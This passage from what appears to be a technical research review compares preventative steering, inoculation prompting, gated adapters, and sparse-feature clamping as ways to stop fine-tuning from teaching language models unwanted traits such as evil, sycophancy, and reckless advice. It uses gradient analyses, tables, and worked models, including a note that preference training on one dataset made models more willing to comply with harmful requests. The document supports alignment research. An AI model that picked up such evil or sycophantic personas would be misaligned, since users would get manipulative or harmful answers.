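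Here "safe" means ordinary fine-tuning on data with only the wanted trait, and "harmful" means ordinary fine-tuning on data with both the wanted and unwanted traits. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. A perfect method would have $\tilde D = 1$ and $\tilde U = 0$.

Suppose the original model never answers in French and never gives reckless advice. Fine-tuning on clean data makes it answer in French 90 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning on the mixed data makes it give reckless advice 40 per cent of the time. A method that produces French 60 per cent of the time and reckless advice 10 per cent of the time has $\tilde D = 0.67$ and $\tilde U = 0.25$. The normalisation gives each experiment equal weight, even if one trait is much easier to teach than another.

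On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than preventative steering. A second version has a trainable gate that adjusts the frozen adapter's contribution on each token. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. A third version gates both adapters, so that the second adapter contributes less where the first contributes more. It suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as preventative steering and kept more of the wanted one.

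The confidence intervals are wide, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, as it was in the comparison with CAFT. The researchers also steered only at strength 5, and the capitals test suggests that a somewhat lower strength might have kept more of the wanted trait, at least on some models.

Three of the experiments used traits or abilities that a prompt could not reliably produce. Preventative steering worked in two of them. In one of these two, a model had to learn French from text written in a cipher without learning to use the cipher. This success is surprising because the model could not use the cipher when asked, so there was little correct use of it from which to extract a vector. The third was the sycophancy experiment, in which steering and CAFT both failed and the adapters partly succeeded.

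### Replacing the vector with a sparse feature

All these preventative-steering experiments use dense vectors, so they don't test clamping a sparse feature. The most obvious reason to try it is the dense vectors' effect on refusals. Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. A hallucination vector, for example, might include a general willingness to answer. An SAE might represent hallucination and refusal as separate features, so a developer could raise one without the other. However, clamping a feature can also have wide side effects.

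A sparse feature could also be too narrow. If an SAE splits evil into separate features for cruelty, deception and contempt, clamping only the cruelty feature would still let training push the weights toward deception and contempt. Clamping all three would restore some of the dense vector's breadth.

Training answers that show the trait probably activate the feature already, so a clamp would add least on the tokens where the trait is strongest. It might even lower the feature's activation on those tokens, whereas preventative steering is meant to raise it. A developer could avoid this by adding the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature, or by setting the clamp above the feature's highest activation in the training data.

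A steering strength can't be used directly as a clamp value, because an SAE direction usually has length 1 and a persona vector does not. If a persona vector is 15 units long, steering at strength 2 adds 30 units. To match that on a token where the feature is inactive, the developer would have to clamp the feature at 30, which may be far above its natural range. A fair comparison would therefore set both methods to prevent the same amount of the trait, then measure how much each one reduces harmless learning and changes refusals.

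The gated adapters offer some indirect evidence about conditional clamps, which act only on tokens where a feature is already active. Gating the frozen adapter kept more of the wanted trait than applying it at full strength everywhere, but suppressed less of the unwanted one. A conditional clamp might have the same trade-off, although the gate learns where to act during training, whereas the SAE determines where a clamp acts.

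## Why steering towards a trait can prevent it

Adding an "evil" vector during fine-tuning leaves a model less evil than it would otherwise be once the vector is removed. There are three main explanations. The vector may account for the evil in the training answers, so the weights have less to learn. It may push the activations so far towards evil that training pushes them back. Or the model may learn to be evil only when the vector is present. *Shifting the Gradient* tests all three, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compares preventative steering with inoculation prompting. More than one explanation seems partly right, and they have different implications for clamping.

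### Explaining the trait away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put the first explanation in mathematical terms. They consider training that rewards some answers more than others and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ the reward, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The best possible trained model is then

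$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reward depends on several independent concepts, such as accuracy and flattery, this factor is the product of one factor per concept. If an intervention already raises the probability of flattering answers by the flattery factor, the weights only have to learn the other factors.

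A simple example shows the same effect when a model is fine-tuned on fixed answers. Suppose the original model flatters 10 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 9) and half the training answers are flattering. Ordinary training raises the odds to 1 to 1. Assume that steering and training each multiply the odds, and that the loss depends only on how well the model predicts whether an answer will be flattering.

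| Steering multiplies the odds by | Flattery when training starts | Loss when training starts | Flattery after training and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no steering) | 10% | 1.20 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.84 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | 0.69 | 10% |
| 81 | 90% | 1.20 | 1.2% |

With a factor of 9, the steered model already flatters as often as the training answers do, so training doesn't change its rate of flattery, and the rate returns to 10 per cent when the steering is removed. With a factor of 81, the loss is as high as it is without steering, but training now reduces flattery. When the steering is removed, the model therefore flatters less than it did originally.

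If preventative steering works only by explaining the trait away, adding the vector should lower the loss on the training answers. *Shifting the Gradient* measured the average loss per token on evil answers before any fine-tuning.

| Added to the model or prompt | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 |
| Evil inoculation prompts | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 |
| Evil vector at strength 2 | 3.968 |
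| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |

The inoculation prompts lowered the loss, as the explanation predicts. The evil vector lowered it only at strengths up to 1, with the lowest value at 0.75, but protection kept improving at higher strengths. The evil score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, and steering reduced it to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. Preventative steering can therefore protect a model while raising the loss.

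This doesn't rule out explaining away at higher strengths. The loss is an average over all the tokens in an answer, many of which have little to do with evil. A strong vector might make the evil tokens easier to predict while making the rest harder to predict. The random vector raised the loss almost as much as the evil one, which suggests that much of the increase comes from general disruption. The team did not measure the loss on the evil tokens separately.

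### Reversing the training signal

The loss shows how wrong the model's predictions are, but not which way training will push the activations. For that, *Shifting the Gradient* uses a gradient cosine. Let $u_t = -\partial L / \partial h_t$ be the direction in which a small change to the activation at token $t$ would lower the loss fastest. Its cosine with a trait vector $v$ is

$$C_t = \frac{u_t \cdot v}{\lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

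and $\bar C$ is the average of $C_t$ over the answer's tokens. A positive value means that the training signal favours more activation along the trait vector, and a negative value means that it favours less.

On 200 evil answers, $\bar C$ at layer 20 was 0.0122 before fine-tuning. Steering with the evil vector at strength 2 reversed its sign, to −0.0214. Inoculation prompts reduced it to 0.0023, and with neutral prompts it was 0.0145. All these values are small because the gradient can point in thousands of independent directions, and the trait vector is only one of them.

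Adding a random vector also made training push against it. But the evil answers had created almost no signal along that random direction to reverse, and the signal towards evil stayed positive.

The loss and the gradient cosine are closely related. Steering at strength $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon v$ to the activation at every token, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \cdot v = -\sum_t u_t \cdot v$$

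As the strength passes the point of lowest loss, the left-hand side changes from negative to positive, so the summed signal along $v$, $\sum_t u_t \cdot v$, must change from positive to negative. Below this strength, fitting the answers requires more of the trait than the vector supplies. Above it, the vector supplies too much, which raises the loss and causes training to push the activations back.

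The measurements agree with the derivation. The loss was lowest at strength 0.75, and $\bar C$ changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The match is approximate because $\bar C$ weights every token equally, whereas the summed signal gives more weight to tokens with large gradients. In 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt, the summed signal changed sign within 0.06 of the strength with the lowest loss, and $\bar C$ changed sign within 0.41 of it.

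The gradient at an activation may not predict how that activation will change, because the optimiser updates weights that every token shares. The team therefore took a single training step on each of 100 evil answers and measured how the activations changed. Steering turned the change away from the evil direction for every answer at layer 20 and for 88 per cent of answers at layer 16.

The full training runs also moved the activations in the expected directions. When measured with no vector or prompt present, the average activation along the evil vector was 5.7 units above its original level after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.2 above it after inoculation prompting, and 7.0 below it after preventative steering. The preventative steering result resembles the last row of the flattery example, in which the trait ends below its original level. Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model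 already has. When the team continued to train an evil model on evil answers, steering at strength 2 left the evil score 61 points lower than training without a defence did, while inoculation prompts left it only 0.7 points lower.

Inoculation prompts might cause the same kind of reversal. Anthropic's version trains a model on examples of cheating on programming tests, with prompts that tell it to cheat. One of the researchers argued in the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, the post that presented this work, that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad persona. The cosine of 0.0023 suggests that the evil prompts mostly removed the signal towards evil in Qwen2.5-7B without reversing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a single evil prompt reversed it, from 0.0034 to −0.0063.

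### Forcing and deleting the signal

A reversed signal might accompany protection without causing it. *Shifting the Gradient* tested this by changing the signal directly. For one pass through the evil data, it altered the gradient at the output of all 28 layers. On each token, it forced the part of $u_t$ along the evil vector to point away from evil, forced it to point towards evil, or deleted it. The table shows the evil scores after training.

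| Defence | Signal unaltered | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the signal away from evil prevented the trait almost completely, even without a vector or prompt. Forcing it towards evil overrode both defences, and also made a model evil when the training answers were harmless, with a score of 97.7. Making the same changes along a random direction, without a defence, left the score between 90.2 and 91.8. So the direction of the signal along the trait vector affects what the model learns.

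Forcing the signal is an extreme intervention, though, because it gives every token the same sign at every layer, while ordinary steering leaves a mix of positive and negative signals across tokens. Forcing it towards evil reduced the coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing it in either direction for longer severely damages the model.

Deleting the signal had almost no effect on an undefended model, which still reached 89.6. One possible reason is that the weights are shared, so an update that moves activations along other directions may also move them along the evil vector, even without a gradient in that direction. The model may also learn evil behaviour along directions that the vector doesn't cover.

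Deletion weakened preventative steering, but about 70 per cent of the protection remained, so much of it must come from other effects of the vector. This is consistent with the evil direction accounting for at most about 8 per cent of the squared size of the gradient change that steering causes at layer 20. Inoculation prompting kept all its protection, so it does not seem to depend on the part of the gradient along that direction.

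### Predicting protection before training

The gradient cosine takes only a forward and a backward pass over a few hundred answers, so a developer could use it to check a vector before fine-tuning. It correctly predicted a surprising asymmetry between the evil and sycophancy vectors. With the evil vector added, the signal pointed clearly away from evil on evil answers and away from sycophancy on sycophantic ones. With the sycophancy vector added, it pointed away from sycophancy but still towards evil. After fine-tuning, the evil vector at strength 5 had reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector at the same strength had reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

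The check also made mistakes. The table gives $\bar C$ on the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the trait scores after fine-tuning.

| Trait | Strength | $\bar C$ without steering | $\bar C$ with steering | Score without steering | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2 | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| Pirate speech | 2 | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
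| Hallucination | 9 | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Spanish | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 79.2 | 0.0 |

Steering gave little protection against hallucination even though the signal clearly reversed, and it blocked Spanish completely even though the signal did not reverse at strength 2. The Spanish result may partly be an accident of the chosen strength, because $\bar C$ was −0.0923 at strength 1.5 and −0.0534 at strength 3. Between those strengths, the loss briefly stopped rising and the signals from different answers cancelled out. Without steering, the sycophancy signal already pointed slightly away from the trait, but the model still became highly sycophantic.

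A larger reversal also doesn't reliably mean a better defence. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at strength 6 shifted the cosine about seven times as far as a single inoculation prompt did, but the prompt protected the model much better.

Another experiment shows that two defences can give similar protection through different gradients. The team measured the average change that inoculation prompts caused in the activations at every layer, then used those changes as steering vectors. Vectors based on three prompts gave an evil score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the prompts themselves. But the gradients under these vectors had an average cosine of 0.428 with the gradients under the prompts, lower than the 0.665 for ordinary gradients. Inoculation prompting is therefore not equivalent to adding its average effect at every layer.

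### What a clamp would keep and lose

A clamp blocks the gradient along a feature's direction wherever the feature is active, which resembles deleting the signal. The score of 89.6 suggests that this blocking alone would do little to prevent a trait, so most of the protection from an upward clamp would have to come from the raised activation.

An upward clamp acts like additive steering where the feature is inactive, so any reversed signal reaches the earlier layers in full. Where the feature is already active, the clamp blocks most or all of that signal. In the closest existing experiment, steering scored 43.2 with the signal deleted, compared with 23.6 for steering alone. The comparison is loose because that experiment deleted the signal along a dense vector at every layer, while a clamp blocks it along a sparse direction at one layer.

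Still, the result gives developers a reason to let the reversed signal through. They can do this by adding the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature, or by treating the clamp's correction as a constant in the backward pass.

The relation between loss and gradient also applies to a clamp. Since $h'_t = h_t + (c - f(h_t))\,d$, raising the strength $c$ by one unit adds one unit of $d$ at every token, and

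$$\frac{dL}{dc} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h'_t} \cdot d$$

A developer could run the training answers through the model at several clamp strengths and find the one with the lowest loss. Above that strength, the overall signal at the clamp pushes towards less of the feature. This doesn't guarantee protection, because the clamp may block the signal and because the cosine check sometimes fails.

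The small effect of deletion seems to conflict with informal tests in the CAFT paper, where removing only the gradients gave most of CAFT's benefit in one of two models. The choice of directions may explain the difference. CAFT's principal components came from comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so they covered changes that training was known to make. The evil vector came from prompting the original model, and training may have changed the model along other directions.

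The CAFT author also argues that blocking gradients requires knowing which directions fine-tuning will change, whereas preventative steering can work with any direction that produces the unwanted behaviour. If this is right, a developer who wants a clamp mainly to block gradients should choose features by comparing a model before and after a trial fine-tuning run. A steering test would be more informative for a clamp meant to supply the trait.

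Training can also compensate for an intervention. Bhalla and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another in each pair. Training on their dataset, Dolci, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, so they tried to strengthen refusal by steering towards it on the preferred answers. The refusal vector then had less effect on the trained models. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Those pairs were teaching the model to avoid refusing, and the vector accounted for some of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

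Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering at a chosen layer gives a model an incentive to counteract the intervention. They got more consistent results by subtracting a concept's score from the reward, which doesn't restrict where in the network the model adapts. A clamp also acts at a fixed layer, so later layers could learn to respond less to the clamped feature. That might help if the feature represents an unwanted trait, but it would hurt if the developer wanted to preserve the feature's normal use.

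In the same study, Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text or emoji, without affecting others. Most methods also reduced the other habits. Using SAE features to adjust the reward or filter the training data had fewer of these side effects, but reduced formatting less overall. They suggest that SAEs split style into narrow features, so a small selection of features misses part of the habit. They did not clamp the features, but clamping might have the same trade-off.

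### Whether the vector acts as a cue

A fixed vector is present throughout training and absent afterwards, so a model could learn to show a trait only when the vector is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They found that training with a fixed but arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. The effect also occurs with ordinary inoculation prompts, where it can suppress traits that the developer wanted the model to learn.

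In *Shifting the Gradient*, a random steering vector did not protect a model from learning the evil trait as well as an evil vector did, which suggests that steering vectors do not work only as cues. When a model was trained on evil answers with a random vector of the same length as the evil one, its evil score was 98 per cent of the score after ordinary fine-tuning. With a sycophancy vector, also scaled to that length, it was 95 per cent.

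Arbitrary prompts did little better in these experiments. Models trained with unrelated facts, such as the speed of light, kept 97 per cent of the evil score on average, and those trained with neutral instructions kept 95 per cent. Prompts about sycophancy, a different trait, led to evil scores between 12.1 and 84.0, so some of them did protect the model.

The team found that the remaining evil behaviour depended on context. They had trained and tested every model with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested the same models with Qwen's default system prompt, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 after preventative steering, and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation prompting. It fell by only 6.7 points in the undefended model and 5.3 in the model trained with a random vector.

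So the evil behaviour that remained after either defence was mostly tied to the system prompt used in training, and a developer who tests only with a new system prompt could miss it. The result also supports a weaker version of the cue explanation, in which the defence makes the trait depend more on the training context even though an arbitrary vector gives no protection.

*Shifting the Gradient* suggests that this result could reconcile its findings with those of Riché and Warncke. It also reports that the protection from inoculation prompting depends on the number of prompts, the length of training and the size of the LoRA matrices. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the benefit comes from conditionalization, but found the amount depends strongly on the set-up.

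A further test in *Shifting the Gradient* makes it harder to distinguish a cue from an explanation of the data. The researchers trained models on evil answers written entirely in capitals, with a single prompt instructing them to use capitals and no mention of evil. The models' evil score was only 18 per cent of its usual level. The prompt described one feature of the answers but suppressed another, as the cue explanation would predict. The researchers therefore claim only that arbitrary cues are not enough, and do not rule out that cues play a part.

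Inoculation can be more selective under other conditions. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capitals, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model answered in English without the prompt but still used capitals. *Shifting the Gradient* reproduced this selectivity with translated answers and the original training settings. When it used its own settings and answers written by the model itself, the same prompt blocked both habits, and only 3 per cent of letters were capitals.

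Varying the prompt's wording should make it a less reliable cue. When Riché and Warncke rephrased their prompts, they sometimes recovered traits they wanted to keep, but often lost much of the protection against unwanted ones. Protection also fell in the evil experiments, where a single prompt gave an evil score of 1.7, a random choice from three prompts gave 31.6, and a choice from ten gave 75.7. For sycophancy, sets of several prompts also protected much less than single prompts, although their gradient cosines before training were similar. *Shifting the Gradient* suggests that the difference comes from how consistent the prompt is from one training step to the next.

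A clamp with a fixed strength is just as consistent, so an experiment with a sparse feature would need similar controls. Researchers could train a second model with a clamp on an unrelated feature that shifts the activations by the same amount, then test both models with the training system prompt and a different one. If the unrelated feature protected against the trait equally well, the protection would depend little on the concept that the chosen feature represents.

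## Early, late and intermittent clamping

No published experiment seems to have varied when a clamp starts and ends during training, whether on a sparse feature or a dense vector. Tang and colleagues tested 13 strengths of preventative steering, and *Shifting the Gradient* varied the strength, the layer and the size of the LoRA matrices, but both kept the vector on for the whole run. The evidence on timing comes instead from measurements during such runs, from models that had already learned a trait when steering began, and from related methods.

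### A worked model

This model is an illustration, not a description of a real network. A single weight, $w$, sets how strongly the model shows a trait. It starts at 0, and the training data call for a level of 1. Steering adds $s$ to the level while it is on, so the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + s - 1)^2$$

and its gradient is $w + s - 1$. Let $t$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps so far. If the steps are small, gradient descent gives

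$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (1 - s) - w$$

The weight therefore moves towards $1 - s$, and over a stretch of length $t$ its distance from that value is multiplied by $e^{-t}$. Suppose the whole run has length 3. Without steering, the distance shrinks from 1 to $e^{-3} = 0.050$, so $w$ ends at 0.950.

Steering at strength 1 supplies the whole trait, so $w$ moves towards 0 while steering is on. If steering is on only for the first half of training, $w$ stays at 0 and then climbs to $1 - e^{-1.5} = 0.777$ in the second half. If steering is on only for the second half, $w$ first climbs to 0.777 and then falls to $0.777 \times e^{-1.5} = 0.173$.

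If the intervention is a clamp that blocks the gradient, as a real clamp does on tokens where its feature is active, the weight can't change while the clamp is on. It changes only in the other half of the run, so it ends at 0.777 whether the clamp is early or late.

| When the intervention is on | Final $w$, additive steering | Final $w$, gradient-blocking clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.950 | 0.950 |
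| First half | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| Second half | 0.173 | 0.777 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |

Late steering undoes learning, while a clamp only suspends it. For a run of length $T$ with the intervention on from $a$ to $b$, the final weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{steer}} = 1 - e^{-T} - s\left(e^{-(T-b)} - e^{-(T-a)}\right), \qquad w_{\mathrm{clamp}} = 1 - e^{-(T-(b-a))}$$

The clamp's effect depends only on its duration, $b - a$, while the effect of steering also depends on how much training follows it. A higher strength can make up for a late start, and a strength of 1.22 in the second half would return $w$ to 0.

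A real upward clamp combines the two behaviours, because it acts like additive steering on tokens where the feature is inactive. If tokens with the feature active and tokens with it inactive each supplied half of the training signal, clamping during the second half of training would leave $w$ at 0.367. Clamping during the first half would leave $w$ at 0.777 whatever the mixture, because there is nothing yet to undo.

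### Why early steps may count for more

The calculation assumes a constant learning rate, but most fine-tuning runs lower the rate over time. Then $t$ is the sum of the learning rates over the steps so far. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first half of the steps contributes three-quarters of the total. If it follows a cosine curve, another common choice, the first half contributes about 82 per cent. The table gives the final weight for each schedule, with the total still at 3 and steering at strength 1.

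| Learning rate | Steering, first half | Steering, second half | Clamp, first half | Clamp, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.777 | 0.173 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| Linear decay | 0.528 | 0.423 | 0.528 | 0.895 |
| Cosine decay | 0.420 | 0.530 | 0.420 | 0.914 |

With linear or cosine learning-rate decay, an early clamp prevents much more than a late one. For steering, linear decay nearly removes the advantage of a late start, and cosine decay reverses it. The main runs in *Shifting the Gradient* use linear decay after a short warm-up, which puts about 54 per cent of the summed learning rate in the first of three passes through the data. This sum is only a rough guide for real runs, because AdamW also rescales each weight's steps.

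Early steps can also matter more if the model could fit the data in several ways. Suppose a model could fit flattering medical answers equally well by learning to flatter everyone, with weight $u$, or only people with medical questions, with weight $v$. The level of flattery on the training data is $u + v$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u + v - 1)^2$. Both weights receive the same gradient, so without a clamp each ends at 0.499.

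A clamp that blocks only $u$ during the first half of training lets $v$ reach 0.777 alone. Both weights then reduce the remaining error, and $u$ ends at 0.106. If the clamp blocks $u$ during the second half instead, $u$ has already reached 0.475 and stays there. The early clamp keeps $u$ smaller because the narrow habit fits most of the data first, leaving little error for the general habit to reduce. Additive steering can't favour one habit over the other in this model, since it changes the error that both weights respond to.

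This resembles CAFT's gender-bias task, in which a model could fit every training example by following either a stereotype or grammar. The calculation suggests that ablating the stereotype only early in training might be enough, because a model that has learned the grammar has no error left to correct. But Casademunt and colleagues ablated it throughout training, so their results don't test this.

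### What happens during a steered run

*Shifting the Gradient* saved checkpoints every 50 steps while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers. With preventative steering at strength 2, the model's evil score jumped early and then stayed level, ending at 33.3. With a set of three inoculation prompts instead, the score rose gradually to 31.6.

The one-pass runs from the gradient experiments fit the same pattern, with an evil score of 23.6 after steering and 1.2 after inoculation prompting. They had their own learning-rate schedule, so they are not identical to the first third of a longer run.

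The prompts also delayed harmless learning. When the evil answers were in capital letters, a model trained with the three prompts learned 9 per cent as much evil and 9 per cent as much capitalisation after one pass as an undefended model had at the same point. After three passes, the figures were 35 and 51 per cent. A developer who looked only at the first checkpoint would overestimate both how well the prompts prevent evil and how much they hold back harmless learning.

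The training signal changed too. The next table gives the average cosine between this signal and the evil vector at layer 20. A positive value means training pushes towards evil.

| Training run | How the team measured the signal | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Without vector or prompt | 0.0122 | −0.0041 |
| Preventative steering | With the vector | −0.0226 | −0.0040 |
| Preventative steering | Without the vector | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |
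| Inoculation prompting | With the prompts | 0.0016 | −0.0047 |

The push away from evil was strongest at the start of the steered run and had mostly disappeared by the end. But in the third row, where the same weights were measured without the vector, the push towards evil was stronger at the end than at the start, which suggests that the vector was still needed.

The worked model behaves similarly. At strength 2, $w$ starts at 0 and moves towards −1, and the downward push on it shrinks from 1 towards 0 as it adjusts to the steering. Without the steering, the data would push $w$ upwards, and this push grows from 1 to nearly 2 as $w$ falls. The fading signal in the real run may therefore mean that the weights have adjusted to offset the vector, which would matter if training continued after the steering was removed.

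The activations also settled. Their shift away from the evil direction, measured without the vector, varied by only 0.6 units over the second half of the steered run. But at strengths of 100 or more, in runs with an earlier version of the evil vector, the activations swung by hundreds of units and the models produced incoherent text.

The reversed signal also faded in other settings. It went from −0.0240 to −0.0087 in Qwen3-4B, from −0.0258 to −0.0049 in Qwen2.5-14B, and from −0.0530 to −0.0041 for pirate speech in Qwen2.5-7B. Spanish was the exception, where it went from 0.0030 to −0.0224.

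The evil score jumped early in training even though the activations were moving away from evil along the vector, which doesn't fit the worked model. The language model must therefore have learned its remaining evil behaviour in some other way, perhaps along directions that the vector misses or through changes in later layers. Since this happened early, a developer might try a high strength at the start and a lower one afterwards. That could block more of the early learning while leaving more room for harmless habits later, but nobody seems to have tested it.

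### When a trait forms

The best time for a clamp also depends on when the model would otherwise learn the trait. For some traits, this seems to happen abruptly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned models with very small LoRA adapters, down to a single rank-1 adapter. It found a short period in which the direction the adapter learned changed sharply, with a corresponding sudden change in the model's behaviour.

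The worked model can produce a similar jump if the trait depends on two weights multiplied together, such as one that detects a situation and one that produces the response. Let both weights start at 0.01, so that their product, $w$, starts at 0.0001. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(1 - w)$$

Learning is slow at first because both weights are tiny. The trait level is 0.04 at $t = 3$ but reaches 0.94 at $t = 6$. A gradient-blocking clamp over the first 3 units of a 9-unit run would delay this rise, but the trait would still reach 0.94 by the end. Measuring the trait at release would be misleading, because it would be almost absent with or without the clamp. To prevent the trait, the clamp would have to last until too little training remained for the rise to happen.

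A sparse feature might provide some warning of an abrupt change during training. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature rose when the share of bad training data was still too small to cause measurable misalignment. They didn't follow a single run over time, though, so it isn't clear that the feature would also rise before an abrupt change.

Other evidence suggests that the direction of learning can become visible early in training. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's answers even when the answers seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained students on the output of steered teachers and compared what the students had learned with the teachers' steering vectors. The similarity exceeded 0.5 for every trait within the first 1,000 steps, and students of teachers steered with random vectors also became closely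 aligned with those vectors. A clamp started after 1,000 steps would therefore be too late to stop a student from first learning the direction.

That result doesn't show that the early steps are decisive. The similarity measure covers only the direction of the change, and the resulting behaviour could keep getting stronger. Also, one fixed vector had influenced all of the students' training data, whereas a fine-tuning set may contain several competing influences.

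An intervention can also come before the harmful data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied a form of inoculation during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and final fine-tuning. The models were later fine-tuned on data that included risky advice. On the topics of that advice, a model trained with the broadest version of the method gave misaligned answers 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a matched model without the intervention. On other topics, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent.

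Two versions of midtraining inoculation used data on other kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as misuse, and still gave some protection against risky advice. So an early intervention can affect how a model learns from data it has not yet seen. However, ordinary inoculation prompting, applied during the harmful fine-tuning, did better than every midtraining version on the topics of the training data. On other topics, the two approaches gave similar results on average. Midtraining inoculation teaches the model something through text, which a clamp doesn't do, so a clamp released before training on the harmful data might have no comparable lasting effect.

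### Starting after the model has learned the trait

The experiments closest to a late start steer a model that already has the trait. *Shifting the Gradient* first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers, which gave it an evil score of 91.7, and then fine-tuned it again on the same answers. The score after the second run was 91.4 without steering, and with steering it depended on how strong the steering was.

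| Strength | Reduction relative to an unsteered second run | Approximate final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 83 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 30 |
| 9 | 88.4 | 3 |

These scores are almost the same as those from steering the original model from the start, so whether the model had already learned to be evil made almost no difference to its final score. At every strength the team tested both ways, the reduction from late steering was within 2.8 points of the increase that early steering had prevented.

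The worked model predicts this result for additive steering, which pulls the weight towards $1 - s$ from any starting point. If steering had only suspended learning, the score would have stayed close to 91. In a model with a milder form of the trait, the score similarly fell from 34.3 to 2.1 with steering at strength 2, compared with 30.3 after a second run without steering.

Starting late worked less well for some other traits. The table compares steering the original model with steering a model that had already learned the trait, both at strength 2.

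| Trait | After ordinary fine-tuning | Steered from the start | Learned first, then steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 91.7 | 33.3 | about 30 |
| Pirate speech | 87.9 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| All capitals | 97.8 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| Optimism | 88.7 | 67.5 | 72.1 |

Late steering removed most of the pirate speech and capitals, but early steering prevented them completely. Hallucination didn't fall at all with a late start, even at strength 9. The evil result also changed when the team computed the loss only on the answers. Early steering then gave a score of 33.9 and late steering 44.2. Steering can undo learning, but starting early is sometimes better and was never much worse in these tests.

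A late start within a single run would probably have less effect than these experiments suggest. The second fine-tuning run lasted three passes, as long as the first, and would have started with a fresh learning-rate schedule. If a developer switched on the vector halfway through a single run with linear learning-rate decay, only about a quarter of the summed learning rate would remain.

Inoculation prompts were much weaker when they were added late. Sets of one to ten prompts lowered the strongly evil model's score by at most 1.6 points. Single prompts lowered the milder model's score from 34.3 to an average of 25.5, but about half of that drop also occurred without them. Both models had already learned to predict the training answers, so little prediction error remained for a prompt to reduce.

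In the original model, the training signal on the mildly evil answers had a cosine of 0.0141 with the evil vector, so training pushed towards evil. After the model had learned the trait, the cosine was −0.0039, and steering at strength 2 changed it to −0.0414. Steering made the model more evil than its training answers, and training then corrected this new error by making the weights less evil.

An upward clamp could create the same kind of error if it were strong enough. But a model that has learned flattery probably activates the flattery feature on more tokens than before. On those tokens, the clamp blocks the gradient along the feature, so the correction can't reach earlier layers. The later a developer starts the clamp, the more it may act like the worked model's gradient-blocking clamp, which keeps a trait from growing but doesn't remove it. Additive steering would avoid this problem.

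### Nine starting points in two small models

An early attempt to compare timings used GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which were already old models. Kannan (2024), in *A Timeline and Analysis for Representation Plasticity in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned them for 12,000 iterations on trivia questions. At nine points, 1,200 iterations apart, Kannan extracted an honesty vector from the model's current activations and used it to change the loss:

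$$L_c = L_o + \alpha\,(L_m - L_o)$$

Here $L_o$ is the ordinary loss, and $L_m$ is the loss after adding the vector, multiplied by the strength $\alpha$, to the model's final activations. Kannan then compared the model's answers to 100 questions with the expected answers.

The highest scores came from the third and eighth points in both models. In GPT-2 Small, they were 0.466 and 0.579, compared with 0.202 without steering. In GPT-2 Medium, they were 0.302 and 0.352, compared with 0.270. Kannan concluded that fine-tuning has critical periods in which a model responds especially well to steering.

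The evidence for such periods is weak. The scores rose and fell irregularly, and in GPT-2 Small they dropped from 0.466 at the third point to 0.217 at the fourth. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third and eighth points in that model differed reliably only from the fourth and sixth. Each point also had its own vector, so a high score could reflect a better vector rather than a better time.

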